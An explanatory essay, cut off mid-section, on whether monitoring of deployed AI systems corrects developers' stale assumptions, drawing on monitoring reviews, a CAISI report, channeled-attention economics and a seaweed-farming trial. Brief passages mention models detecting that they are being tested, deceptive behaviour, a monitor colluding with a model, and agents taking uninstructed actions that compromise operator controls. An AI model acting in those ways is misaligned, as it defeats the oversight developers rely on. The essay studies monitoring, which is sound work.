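# Whether monitoring of deployed AI systems corrects developers' outdated assumptions about their behaviour

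## What it means for monitoring to correct an assumption

AI developers rely on beliefs about how their systems behave when they write the systems' instructions, choose what to check and tell customers what to expect. A developer may believe that its chatbot refuses a certain kind of request, that people use it mostly for short tasks, or that it can't finish a certain kind of job without help. Tests before release usually support such beliefs, but the system, its users and its surroundings keep changing, so the beliefs can go out of date. The question is whether the checks that developers run after release correct the outdated beliefs.

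In an invented example, a boiler manufacturer puts an assistant on its website in January to answer customers' questions from the product manuals. Before release, staff ask it 200 questions that the manuals don't answer. It admits that it doesn't know in 190 cases, and the staff conclude that it doesn't guess. By July it would admit ignorance on only 120 of 200 such questions and make up plausible answers to the other 80. Nobody at the company knows this, because the staff watch only the assistant's response time, its share of failed requests and the share of customers who click "helpful". All three look as good as they did in January, partly because customers who have just received a confident answer have no reason to complain yet.

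In July the staff hold a stale assumption, which is a belief about how a system behaves that was reasonable when they formed it but is no longer true. A stale assumption differs from a belief that was wrong from the start because it was based on real evidence, which makes checking it again look like a waste of time. The staff could have discovered the error by measuring the share of unanswerable questions that the assistant answers anyway. This share is the relevant quantity, meaning the number that would be different if the assumption were false.

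Monitoring means recording and examining what a system does while it is in use, whether by the company or an outsider. It draws on production traffic, the real requests a deployed system receives and the answers it gives. A routine evaluation is a fixed set of tests the developer runs at each release or on a schedule, like the 200 questions above if the company had kept asking them.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describes monitoring as collecting and analysing data from a running system to determine whether it continues to operate as expected. On this account, monitoring begins when someone defines the expected behaviour, a baseline for comparison and an acceptable range. The people who design a monitor therefore base it on what they already believe. The boiler company's staff thought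 the assistant didn't guess, so they saw no point in counting guesses. The theory of limited attention deals with why sensible people leave such data unexamined.

### Three ways an assumption goes stale

The developer may update the model. Suppose the boiler company's supplier ships a new version trained to be more helpful, and this version tends to offer something rather than nothing.

People may also start to use the system differently. The January questions were about topics clearly missing from the manuals. By July, professional installers are using the assistant and asking about error codes that closely resemble codes in the manuals. The assistant guesses at these, although the model hasn't changed since the staff tested it.

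The tools and surroundings can also change. Suppose the company replaces the search tool that fetches passages from the manuals. The old tool returned nothing when no passage matched, but the new one always returns the closest passage, so the assistant always has some text to answer from.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives much the same reasons why tests before release stop describing a system: the data shifts, users adapt to the system's outputs, new uses appear, and the model sits among other components that a benchmark leaves out. Engineers have older names for part of this. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) defines data drift as a shift of the inputs away from the training data, and concept drift as a change in the relationship between inputs and predictions. An example of concept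 drift is when the manufacturer shortens its warranty, so that customers ask the same question as before but the old answer is now wrong.

A routine evaluation catches some of these changes better than others. If the staff asked the assistant their 200 questions again in July, they would discover the effect of the model update. They would miss the installers, whose questions aren't in the set, and the result would still be 95%. They would catch the new search tool only if the test ran through the whole live system and not just the model.

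### From event to correction in five steps

Five things have to happen for monitoring to correct an outdated assumption. Any of them can fail, and the failures look quite different from one another.

1. The operator records the behaviour. If the boiler company deletes conversations after a day to protect privacy, or if the guessing happens inside a reseller's app, there is nothing to examine.

2. Someone computes the relevant quantity. A failure here leaves the conversations on a disk, where nobody counts the made-up answers. Naveed and colleagues write of silent failures, in which a system stays available and returns technically valid responses while their quality falls. Counting is real work, too: a person or a grader (a model or program that labels outputs) has to decide which answers the manuals support. The 2025 review by Naveed and colleagues points out that correct answers are often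 unavailable while a system is running, so engineers use shifts in its inputs or predictions as stand-ins.

3. Someone notices the mismatch. The number has to reach a person who knows what it ought to be. It can easily disappear into an average. If 5% of customers' questions are unanswerable, a rise in guessing from 5% to 40% of those questions adds only 1.75 percentage points to the assistant's overall error rate.

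4. The people who hold the belief revise it. An analyst may show the figure to the team and hear that the sample was odd or that the grader mislabels things (which is sometimes true). Or the analyst changes her mind and the person who writes the customer guidance never hears of it.

5. Practice changes. Everyone may agree that the assistant guesses and still do nothing, because the fix is nobody's job or because it would delay a launch.

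A company can also change its practice without correcting its assumption. After a week of complaints, it might go back to the previous model without finding out what was wrong with the new one, and the next update may well bring the same problem back.

An earlier review, which Naveed and colleagues cite, also has five steps: define, measure, assess, act and control. None of those names refers to a belief. That's fine for many purposes, since an engineer can repair a fault without asking what anyone had assumed. But the steps are too coarse for tracking whether outdated assumptions get corrected, because the people concerned may have the measurement for months without changing their minds.

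Work on safety cases comes closer to the fourth step. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use, and some methods express confidence in its claims as probabilities. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) leaves for further work how to update those probabilities from safety indicators collected after deployment. On the fifth step, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes between detecting a mismatch, changing the system, and deciding whether the earlier safety claim can carry over to the changed system. A successful repair doesn't settle whether the claim carries over. If the boiler company retrains its assistant in August, the 95% from January is evidence about the version before retraining.

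Naveed and colleagues found broad automated support for observing systems, detecting problems and communicating them, but people still do much of the work of configuring the monitors, investigating what they detect and responding. In the five steps, software does much of the recording and arithmetic, while people make most of the choices about what to compute and do nearly everything after an alert. There is little evidence that any of this works. Of 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluate the monitoring in live production.

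Having a monitoring system is also different from using it. Under the scoring rubric in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), a team with a monitoring plan or a working monitoring system reaches the top level only if it uses the outputs regularly.

### What practitioners told CAISI

In March 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report surveys the field, drawing on 87 papers and three workshops, held in April and May 2025, with more than 200 people from government, companies, universities and civil society. It sorts monitoring into six categories.

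| Category | Question | A problem that participants or papers raised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Detecting drift and falling performance |
| Operational | Does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Little knowledge of how users behave |
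| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour by the system |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Few checks for breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Harm too diffuse for incident logs |

Outdated assumptions can fall into any category. The boiler company monitors its response times (operational) and "helpful" clicks (human factors), but its false belief is about functionality.

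Many of the problems that Rao and colleagues collect arise in the first two steps. A developer whose model runs inside another firm's product may not know how people use it unless that firm monitors the use and shares what it finds, which privacy commitments to business customers can prevent. Employers can't see what staff do with AI on personal accounts. Participants complained that even when data exist, "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and that they lacked reliable reference answers to compare outputs with. They also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of studying whatever data are easy to get, such as response times and clicks. Some models can also detect that they are being tested (evaluation awareness), so a clean result from routine evaluation may not describe how they behave with real users.

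Participants made fewer and vaguer remarks about the later steps. They asked whether anyone had established baselines and what deviation should trigger a review. One found it unclear what the plan is once an anomaly turns up, and another asked who can act on a finding. The closest anyone came to the fourth step was asking what assumptions the discussion of monitoring started from, which the report lists under missing baselines.

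The report is evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but not of how common each difficulty is. CAISI staff took notes, and two reviewers sorted the anonymous remarks by theme. The literature search stopped in June 2025, so the report offers little evidence about the far more capable agents of 2026. But if a couple of hundred people whose work touches monitoring spend most of their time on what to record and what to count, their organisations probably also pay little attention to whether the results change anyone's mind.

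### A register of assumptions

One proposal addresses the assumptions directly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts about risk models, which estimate how likely an AI system is to contribute to some harm and how bad the harm would be. These models rest on many assumptions, including how often attackers attempt a given scenario, how much expertise each step of an attack takes, how well defences work, and how far the AI system's abilities translate into practical help for an attacker. Modellers make these assumptions at the start, and any of them may later become false.

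The paper proposes a system that tracks the assumption behind each parameter, together with its evidence and a level of confidence. When new information arrives, for example from threat intelligence, incident databases or logs of how attackers use a model, the maintainers can look up which assumptions it calls into question. Participants didn't agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally thought that changes in the evidence should trigger an update and that a fixed schedule alone wouldn't be enough. A fixed schedule is too slow when things change quickly and wastes effort when they don't. Jackson and colleagues list several plausible triggers, including the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack and a new capability evaluation.

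Such an assumption register could easily include beliefs about behaviour. The boiler company's entry might read: "The assistant does not guess. Evidence: 190 of 200 test questions, January. Confidence: high. Check again if the model, the search tool or the customers change." The entry would also need to name the relevant quantity, which the workshop's proposal doesn't mention. Otherwise, whoever rechecks it in July may look at the clicks instead.

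One of the triggers on the list is the invalidation of a core assumption, but somebody must first find out that the assumption is false, which is the hard part. People can also register only the assumptions they recognise, and developers don't always write down even those. One developer's framework acknowledges that its safety cases depend on many assumptions, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults it for not spelling them out. Where automated monitoring is the safeguard, the review suggests that the missing assumptions might include that the model's written reasoning is faithful or that the monitor and the model don't collude. The workshop's register is a suggestion, and Jackson and colleagues report no trial of it.

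### What gets written up and what doesn't

The evidence on how often monitoring works is incomplete. When an outdated assumption leads to a public failure, journalists cover it, the company publishes an explanation and researchers study it. But an engineer who notices an odd number, realises that the team had something wrong and changes a setting usually has no reason to tell anyone outside the company.

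Participants in the CAISI workshops described the same bias. One said that the incidents people track are "so dependent on news coverage", and others pointed to weak incentives to report and to how much relevant information is proprietary. Jackson and colleagues add that developers who disclose a risk before they have a remedy may face legal or reputational consequences, which gives them strong reasons to keep quiet unless they have some protection.

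New reporting channels will supply some of the missing information. On 16 October 2026 NIST and two other US agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. An incident requires an agent to take significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The agencies separately define a near-miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming an incident, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They ask developers to share both with the government, and details with the public where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. These definitions would not cover a boiler assistant that has started to guess, or the engineer's quiet fix.

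Published cases can't show how often monitoring works, because quiet corrections and unnoticed errors can both be missing from the public record. Suppose that 100 assumptions go stale across the industry in a year and 10 of them end in public failures. Monitoring might quietly correct 70 of the others and leave 20 unnoticed, or correct 10 and leave 80 unnoticed. The public record would show the same 10 failures either way, even though monitoring worked seven times as often in the first scenario. A well-documented case can still show the sequence of events inside a single company: what it had recorded, what it computed, who noticed and when, and what people did next.

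## Why data can leave a wrong belief in place

Most people expect that enough feedback will correct any mistake. A gambler who thinks that a run of reds makes black more likely will see more long runs than he expects. Someone who overrates her self-control will keep overindulging more than she planned. By the same reasoning, the boiler manufacturer only has to keep its assistant running until it has made up so many answers that the staff can't miss them. Economists often build this expectation into their models by assuming either that people's beliefs are accurate to begin with or that rich feedback will make them accurate.

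Many people stay wrong even with plenty of feedback. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) collects examples. Investors with large portfolios choose what to sell so badly that they would do better selling at random. Firms keep paying for search adverts that lose money. Zambian farmers go hungry in the same season every year, although they could budget to avoid it. One family of explanations is based on people's limited attention.

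### Scarce attention

Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, modelled people whose actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity, as if all their news of the world came over a slow telephone line. They can't take everything in, so they choose what to take in. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, a review of the work that followed, give the example of a manager who has to set a price without knowing the state of the market. She can find out anything she likes about the market, but finding out takes effort. In the standard version of the theory she maximises

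expected profit − λ × I(price; market)

where I is the mutual information between the price and the state of the market (roughly, how much she has reduced her uncertainty) and λ is the cost of each unit of information. If pricing mistakes hurt most when demand is low, she watches closely for low demand and prices more roughly the rest of the time. Doubling the profits at stake affects her attention in the same way as halving λ, so she makes smaller mistakes when more depends on them.

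The manager knows roughly what each piece of information is worth before she decides whether to get it, but the boiler company's staff wrongly put the value of counting made-up answers at zero. If they could judge that value as well as she can, the company would be fairly safe, because someone would count made-up answers once they became expensive enough.

*Selective Attention and Learning* (Schwartzstein, 2014) models a person who makes forecasts from freely available information but attends to a variable only if he currently believes it helps with the forecast. He can't later recall what he didn't attend to. He applies Bayes' rule to what he remembers and doesn't try to fill in the rest. Someone who starts out doubting that a variable matters may therefore never collect the evidence that it does.

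This model relies partly on forgetting, so a company with complete logs seems able to avoid the problem. The company didn't check how long its conversations were last year, but it can still check now.

### Channeled attention

The paper by Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues rules out that possibility. It is still a working paper. Gagnon-Bartsch's website lists it as "Revise and Resubmit" at the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, and Rabin's list of working papers dates it to August 2023.

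The setting is favourable for learning. A person repeatedly faces the same sort of decision. She can see how the choices she didn't make would have turned out, she can go back to any past data she thinks useful, and attending to it takes almost no effort. She also reasons correctly from whatever she notices. Her only mistake is to start with a misspecified model, a set of beliefs that assigns zero probability to the truth. The paper considers only errors that she would discover if she attended to everything. It describes the result as a stress test, since an error that survives under these conditions is likely to survive under worse ones.

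What she notices depends on her theory of the world. Write h for the full history of what has happened and n(h) for the summary of it that she keeps in mind. Her way of summarising the history and acting on the summary is a *sufficient attentional strategy* if she expects to do no worse with it than with any other strategy. When her payoffs don't depend on past events, this means that

max E[u(x, y) | n(h)] = max E[u(x, y) | h]

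where x is her action, y is what happens, u is her payoff, and she takes both maxima over the actions open to her. The expectation E is her own, calculated from her own possibly false theory. So the strategy may be a terrible one, as long as it looks fine to her. It is *minimal* if she couldn't discard any more information and still think it sufficient. The authors mostly study minimal strategies, since even a tiny cost of attention is a reason to drop data that look useless.

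To work out whether she will discover her error, they compare her theory with an alternative, usually the truth, by taking the ratio

R = P(what she has noticed | her theory) / P(what she has noticed | the truth)

and following it as data accumulate. Her theory is *attentionally unstable* if there is a positive chance that R comes arbitrarily close to zero (formally, that its limit inferior is zero). What she has noticed is then infinitely more likely under the truth, and the authors assume that she abandons her theory. Otherwise the theory is *attentionally stable*. An attentionally stable error is thus a false belief that survives because the data which would refute it look irrelevant to the person who holds it.

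The ratio matters because an observation isn't evidence against a belief just because the belief made it unlikely. Any particular sequence of 1,000 tosses is extremely improbable if the coin is fair, yet most sequences give no reason to doubt that it is. A run of 1,000 heads does, because a biased coin is an obviously better explanation.

Proposition 1 in the paper is that a person with a minimal strategy never notices anything she had thought impossible, even when it happens to her. If she is certain that an event can't occur, she has no use for a category that separates it from other events. For example, someone who believes that all doctors agree about her condition follows the advice of one and ignores the others, so she never learns that they disagree.

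According to Proposition 2, she can get by each time if she notices only which of her options is best now. We can therefore check whether an error can last by working out the series of answers she would get and seeing whether that series alone becomes vastly more likely under the truth than under her theory. For example, a man who overrates his self-control can ask himself every morning whether he wants to go to the gym today, and answer honestly, without ever asking why the answer is so often no.

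### The cold medicine

The paper's main example is a patient who keeps catching colds. Each time, she can buy a medicine or do without. She doesn't know how often she recovers quickly with the medicine, and she is certain but wrong about how often she recovers quickly without it.

The original example uses symbols; the numbers here are invented. Half of all colds clear up quickly, with or without the medicine, but the patient believes that only 10% of untreated colds do. A quick recovery is worth $10 to her, and the medicine costs $2. She keeps track of her treated colds and correctly learns that half of them clear up quickly. She credits the medicine with the difference between 10% and 50%, which makes a dose seem worth $4, so she keeps buying it.

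The evidence against her belief is easy to get. In the paper's example, she has an acquaintance who always makes the opposite choice, so she can see how untreated colds turn out. Suppose the acquaintance has had 20 of them, and 10 cleared up quickly. That result is about 27,000 times less likely under her theory than under the truth. But she thinks she already knows how untreated colds go, so she counts only treated ones. She is right about those, so R doesn't approach zero.

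She would be better off if she had been less sure of herself. Suppose she had thought that either 12.5% or 25% of untreated colds clear up quickly, and needed to know which before deciding whether to buy the medicine. She would have counted how many did, and the result would have matched neither figure. This is incidental learning, in which someone discovers an error through data they were watching for another reason.

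Whether someone stops believing in a useless remedy also depends on the ailment. A man who believes in a miracle cure for baldness will eventually notice that he keeps buying it and still has no hair. Colds go away without treatment, so a patient who buys a useless cold remedy may see nothing strange in her own purchases.

### The developer and the 158 failures

A developer can make the same kind of mistake with its failure counts. In an invented example, a developer is sure that conversation length doesn't affect how often its chatbot fails, which might have been true of an earlier version. In fact, the chatbot fails in 0.1% of short conversations and 3% of long ones, and long ones make up 2% of traffic. Among 100,000 conversations, there are about 98 failures in short ones and 60 in long ones, for a total of 158.

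Suppose the developer is unsure of the overall failure rate and estimates it by counting failures. It finds 158 in 100,000 conversations and revises its estimate to 0.158%. A rate of 0.158% at every conversation length predicts 158 failures, but so do the true rates, which vary with length. The total therefore gives the developer the average without showing the effect of length, and counting failures in another 100,000 conversations of the same kind wouldn't show it either.

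Suppose instead that the developer was sure the rate was 0.1%, and that it counts failures only because it owes the customer a refund for each one. It expects to pay about 100 refunds, with a standard deviation of about 10, but has to pay 158. Because that is nearly six standard deviations too many, someone looks further. If they split the data by length, they find 60 failures in 2,000 long conversations, where a single rate of 0.158% for all conversations predicts about 3. The split counts are more than 10^57 times as likely under the two true rates as under that single rate.

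Both developers were certain that length didn't matter. The second also held a false belief about the overall rate, and this extra mistake exposed the mistake about length. Proposition 3 in the paper generalizes this. A person who rules out in advance a possibility she would have come to accept may later be surprised and discover that something is wrong. But if she rules out one that the data would have led her to reject anyway, she has less reason to look at the data, which can only help her error persist.

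Without the refunds, a developer that was certain of the 0.1% figure would have had no reason to count failures, and it would have stayed wrong about both the rate and the role of length.

The surprising total also doesn't show that length matters. The developer could conclude that the rate is 0.158% and stop there, or split the failures by language and time of day and find nothing. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues specify when a person gives up a theory but not what she believes next, and many false theories fit 158 failures better than a rate of 0.1% does.

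The first developer may still discover its mistake by luck. Suppose it has counted about 158 failures a month for a year when the share of long conversations doubles to 4%. The monthly total rises to about 216, more than four standard deviations above what a fixed rate predicts. If the developer believes that the rate is fixed, it has to explain the increase. But if it believes that failure rates drift from month to month, it will simply update its estimate again. In the paper's example, a shopkeeper who vaguely believes that demand fluctuates can likewise stay mistaken about demand, because fluctuation seems to explain the mismatch.

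### Which errors last

Some errors can persist whatever a person's goals are, at least while her situation stays the same from one period to the next. The paper finds three kinds of such errors, and three other kinds that she discovers if she has the right reasons to pay attention. Most of the examples here come from the paper.

| Can last whatever her goals | Comes to light under some goals |
| --- | --- |
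| Being certain of everything relevant, such as exactly how well each treatment works | Being unsure, but only between wrong figures, such as 12.5% or 25% when the truth is 50% |
| Ignoring a possible outcome, such as a quick recovery without medicine | Expecting an impossible outcome, such as an oil that makes a man ten years younger |
| Ignoring a variable that matters, such as whether an infection is of a type that needs antibiotics | Tracking a variable that doesn't matter, such as which people the useless oil suits best |

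The developer's belief about length is in the bottom left cell, since it ignores a variable that matters. If the developer had instead believed that failures were more common on Mondays and planned its staffing accordingly, it would have counted failures by day of the week and, after a few months, found seven similar rates. People who draw a needless distinction collect the data that refute it in this way. The paper suggests that this is why we rarely see people use categories that are too fine, although they often use ones that are too coarse.

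Bigger errors can be less likely to be corrected than smaller ones, because they can give people less reason to collect data. A patient who thinks that untreated colds never clear up quickly is further from the truth than one who is unsure whether 12.5% or 25% of them do, but she has less reason to keep count.

An error can cause large losses and still last. "Channeled Attention and Stable Errors" proves that for any misspecified model of the kind it studies, there is some situation in which the error is attentionally stable and the losses are arbitrarily large. In models of rational inattention, by contrast, people are more likely to overlook small mistakes than big ones. The paper's example is a bagel seller studied by the economist Steven Levitt, who found that the seller made sensible quantities of bagels but charged the wrong price. A wrong forecast of sales at the actual price would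 have shown up in the accounts as unexpected profits or losses. But the seller was wrong about how many bagels would sell at a different price, and the accounts never contradicted that belief, although Levitt was able to find the mistake using the seller's own data.

Delegating decisions makes it easier to keep a wrong belief. Many shoppers react much more strongly to a price rise from $14.99 to $15.00 than to other one-cent rises. In the paper's example, a ride-hailing firm doesn't know this, and its pricing algorithm assumes that demand falls smoothly as prices rise. If the firm's managers had to study demand each time they set a price, they might notice the sharp drop at $15.00. With the algorithm, they only need to notice that they are using it. Proposition 6 generalises the example: if a person can delegate her decisions to someone or something that chooses as she would under her own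 theory, her error can always be stable. The same would be true of a developer that lets an automated check approve releases based on one overall failure rate. Its engineers see that the check has passed but never examine the conversations used to calculate the rate.

According to the second half of Proposition 6, giving a person permanent access to the complete record of the past doesn't make a stable error unstable. If she had thought the record contained anything useful, she would already have been paying attention to it. If memory is imperfect, a complete record can even make things worse, because someone who knows she can look things up later has less reason to notice them now. A patient who keeps a diary of her pills learns how often she forgets them only if she reads it. A complete archive therefore secures only the first of the five steps from event to correction.

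An outsider can sometimes find what insiders miss, even without knowing anything they don't. In the paper's example, a shopkeeper knows that local demand is low and wrongly believes that a low price is best when demand is low. She hires a consultant who shares this belief but doesn't know whether demand is high or low. To find out, the consultant has to study sales at both low and high prices, and she sees that they don't match what she expected under either level of demand. The shopkeeper never studied those sales because she already knew that demand was low.

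So a careful briefing can keep a newcomer from noticing a mistake. If the shopkeeper had begun by explaining that demand was low, the consultant would have had no reason to study the sales. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite an experiment by Esponda and others (2022) in which participants made the same kind of prediction many times, with full feedback. Participants who knew some of the underlying probabilities from the start were less likely to stop neglecting base rates, a common error, than those who had to learn those probabilities from experience.

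### Giving the truth zero probability

A person who gives the truth a probability of exactly zero is somewhat artificial. Real developers who believe that length doesn't matter would presumably admit, if asked, that it might. The paper concedes that a person who gave the truth even a tiny probability would eventually notice her error.

They defend the assumption that a person gives a neglected possibility zero probability in three ways. Zero may describe quite well what it is like when a possibility has never occurred to someone. It also doesn't guarantee that her error persists, because she would discover it if she attended to everything. And they pair it with an equally extreme assumption in the other direction, that she attends fully to anything that might ever prove useful. They think the two exaggerations together fairly approximate reality, in which people give neglected possibilities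 a small probability and attention takes slight effort.

This works reasonably well for ordinary cases. Suppose the developer thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that length matters, and that knowing about it would save $500,000. Splitting the data is then worth $50, so the developer won't ask for it if it takes an analyst half a day. If the saving were $50 million, the split would be worth $5,000, and a sensible developer would ask for it. When the probability is small but not zero, higher stakes do attract attention, much as they do in Sims's theory. The claim that errors can be arbitrarily costly and still last is therefore less robust than the rest of the theory, and it applies best to possibilities that nobody has thought of.

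Another limitation is that people notice some things whether or not they are useful. The paper acknowledges that a mushroom cloud on the horizon would get anyone's attention, but argues that a single striking event seldom refutes a theory, and that what people miss is usually a pattern that builds up over time. The developer's staff may well remember a long conversation that went badly and led a customer to complain, but they would have to compare failure rates to learn that long conversations fail thirty times as often as short ones.

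The psychological evidence supports the model's assumption about attention more than its conclusions about learning. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, many people who were counting passes in a film of basketball players didn't notice someone in a gorilla suit walk across the court. In another experiment, radiologists looking for cancerous nodules missed a gorilla on the scan that was 48 times the size of an average nodule, even when eye-tracking showed that they had looked straight at it. People who are looking for one thing can therefore miss another in plain view. But neither the experiments nor the model, which describes one person at a time, establishes how long a company with many employees would keep missing a pattern in its logs.

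### Missing data and motivated reasoning

Inattention is one possible reason a wrong belief survives, and the simplest alternative is that the person doesn't have the data. A shop that has only ever charged one price may not know how much it would sell at another, and finding out could be expensive. Economists call it a self-confirming equilibrium when people act sensibly on beliefs that fit everything they observe, but the observations that would contradict those beliefs never arise. Likewise, a developer that ends every conversation after 20 messages gets no data from longer ones. More generally, a safeguard against some behaviour can remove the evidence about whether the model would still behave that way.

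*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) gives a framework that covers both this case and people who have the data but no correct theory to fit to them. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each person does what is best given her belief, and her belief is the closest to the truth of those she considers possible. The closest belief is the one with the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's true probability to the probability she gives it. The average is weighted by how often her own behaviour produces each situation, so what she does affects which belief fits best.

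One of their examples is an instructor who doesn't know about regression to the mean. A student performs twice, and the two performances are unrelated. In between, the instructor praises or criticises him, which has no effect. She believes, however, that the second performance will equal the first plus the effect of what she said. If she praises everyone who does better than average and criticises everyone else, the students she praises get worse by 0.8 standard deviations on average, and the students she criticises improve by as much. She concludes that criticism works and praise backfires. She has taken all these results into account and chosen the best theory available to her, but every theory available to her is wrong.

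The first developer's estimate of 0.158% is also a best fit of this kind, since it is the single failure rate closest to the truth. If the developer then saw the failures split by length, in Esponda and Pouzo's framework it would keep looking for the best single rate, because it considers nothing else possible. In the framework of Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues, it would see that any single rate fits badly and give up the assumption that one applies.

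Motivated reasoning is a different sort of explanation. People sometimes interpret evidence in the way that suits them, or refuse to acknowledge a conclusion they have reached. A developer might see results split by length and decide that the sample was unrepresentative, because taking the results seriously would delay a launch. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues accept that this happens, but set it aside to show that errors can last even when nobody's pride or interests are involved.

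The three explanations predict different responses to help. If data are missing, collecting them should be enough. Once the developer lets some conversations run past 20 messages, it can learn how often they fail. If the problem is attention, more raw data will not help, but a short summary of data the developer already has may change its mind at once. Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein tried both raw data and a summary with Indonesian seaweed farmers. If the problem is motivation, people will resist even the summary, asking for a bigger sample or finding fault with the grader.

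People can resist a summary without engaging in motivated reasoning. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues warn that telling people the truth, even with supporting data, may have little effect if they see no reason to pay attention. An engineer who gets forty reports a week and ignores the one about conversation length may not be protecting a belief. To tell, it helps to know whether she read the report and what she said about it.

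The direction of the errors can also help distinguish motivated reasoning from inattention. Motivated reasoning should mostly produce beliefs that are convenient for the people who hold them, such as that the product is safe or that the launch can go ahead. Inattention should also produce inconvenient ones. If a developer keeps believing that its model can't do something it now does well, and loses sales as a result, wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation. Another test is to offer a bonus for accurate failure estimates, which ought to weaken a motivated belief but may not change the mind of a developer who is sure the estimate is already accurate.

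Inside a company, one of these causes can also produce another. A manager who would rather not know about long conversations can decide not to record their length. Two years later, the engineers who have taken over the system would be glad to know, but they don't have the data. Someone who examined only the engineers' situation would correctly find that data were missing, but would have to go back to the manager's decision to find out why.

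## The seaweed farmers who had the data and did not learn

If lack of data were the only reason people stayed wrong, those with decades of experience in the same job would make few mistakes. *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) tested this with seaweed farmers in Nusa Penida, a district of Bali in Indonesia. A crop there takes 35 to 40 days, and the farmers had an average of 18 years of experience, enough time for well over a hundred harvests.

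The farmer drives stakes into the shallow sea floor and strings lines between them. He cuts seaweed from the last harvest into pieces, called pods, and ties them along the lines. He has to decide how far apart to put the lines and the pods, how big to cut the pods, when to harvest, and how to dry the crop, among other things. A bigger pod may grow more in still water but is more likely to break in waves.

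In 2007 field staff questioned 489 farmers about their methods. Nearly all could say how far apart their lines were and how far apart they ought to be. But 86% couldn't say how big their pods were, and 87% wouldn't guess the best size. When the staff weighed the pods, they found that the weight typically varied by 39 g within one farmer's plot and averaged about 106 g. Each farmer was in effect testing different pod sizes every season but not using the results.

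### Trials on the farmers' own plots

The researchers picked 117 of these farmers at random for a trial. Another 115 carried on as usual for comparison, according to *The Impact of Information Provision on Farmer Decision Making in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials.

The researchers also assigned farmers at random to one of two versions of the trial. In the "sort" version, 65 farmers cut their pods as usual, and field staff divided them into small, medium and large before planting them on separate lines. This tested whether a farmer could do better with sizes he already used. In the "weight" version, 52 farmers planted pods of set weights across a wider range and compared gaps of 15 cm and 20 cm between pods. Each trial used about 300 pods. The farmers saw or helped with the planting, weighing, harvesting and recording, so they had access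 to all the raw results.

The results suggested that pod size was costing them a lot of money.

| Change in pod size | Median estimated gain in income | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sort: from the farmer's average to his best | 7.06% | 2.92% to 14.19% |
| Sort: from his worst to his best | 23.3% | 19.00% to 28.18% |
| Weight: from his average to the best size tested | 37.87% | 23.60% to 58.86% |

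The farmers did keep track of spacing, and they had got it right. For 80% of those in the weight version, the better gap was 15 cm, which most of them already used.

The income figures are projections. Hanna and colleagues didn't measure the farmers' later income. They assumed seaweed prices would hold and the farmers would change nothing else.

### The raw results and the summary

In April and May 2008, after the trials, the staff went back to see whether the farmers had changed anything. They then gave each trial farmer a table of the returns on his own plot, marked the best method, and explained the difference between his usual pod size and his best one. About two months later they visited again.

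| Trial farmers relative to the comparison group | After the trial | After the summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share reporting a change in technique | +7 percentage points (not significant) | +16 percentage points (significant at 5%) |
| Measured pod size | −2 g (not significant) | +7 g (significant at 10%) |

So taking part in the trial made no detectable difference, and the summary apparently did, though the evidence for its effect is mixed. The gap between 7 and 16 percentage points could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The corresponding gap in measured pod size is much harder to put down to chance (p = 0.003), but the 7 g increase is no longer significant when the analysis allows for fixed differences between individual farmers. The increase was about 11 g in the sort group and only 2 g in the weight group, which had more to gain.

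Average pod size is also a crude measure of learning. About 30% of the sort group had done best with their smallest pods, so if all the farmers had followed their own results, some of the changes would have cancelled out in the average.

A bigger problem is that every farmer in the trial received the summary, and nobody received a summary without a trial, so the experiment can't show whether the table would have worked by itself, or how much the conversation and the recommendation contributed. Advice alone probably wouldn't have changed the farmers' methods. Only about 10% had said beforehand that they would change them on the recommendation of the government or a charity, compared with about 40% who said they would because of results from other plots. The farmers also knew that a summary was coming, which gave them less reason to study the raw results. Hanna and colleagues reply that a farmer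 who thought size mattered would still have wanted to use the results in the meantime.

"Learning Through Noticing" also considers whether the farmers couldn't do the sums or couldn't see the differences in size. Both seem unlikely, because the farmers handled spacing well and their pods varied by about a third of the average weight. The paper's theory of limited attention fits better because it predicts that people will make mistakes in the parts of their work where they don't know what they currently do. A simple test in other settings is to ask people for the relevant number before showing them any data. An engineer who can't say how often her chatbot fails in long conversations may be overlooking those failures, as the farmers overlooked pod size.

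One possible reason the farmers knew their spacing but not their pod size is that the gaps between pods are still visible at harvest. A farmer would have to remember the original pod size for five weeks to connect it with the yield. A developer can have the same trouble linking a result to its cause if it stores complaints separately from the settings that produced the answers.

### Two hundred rounds of feedback

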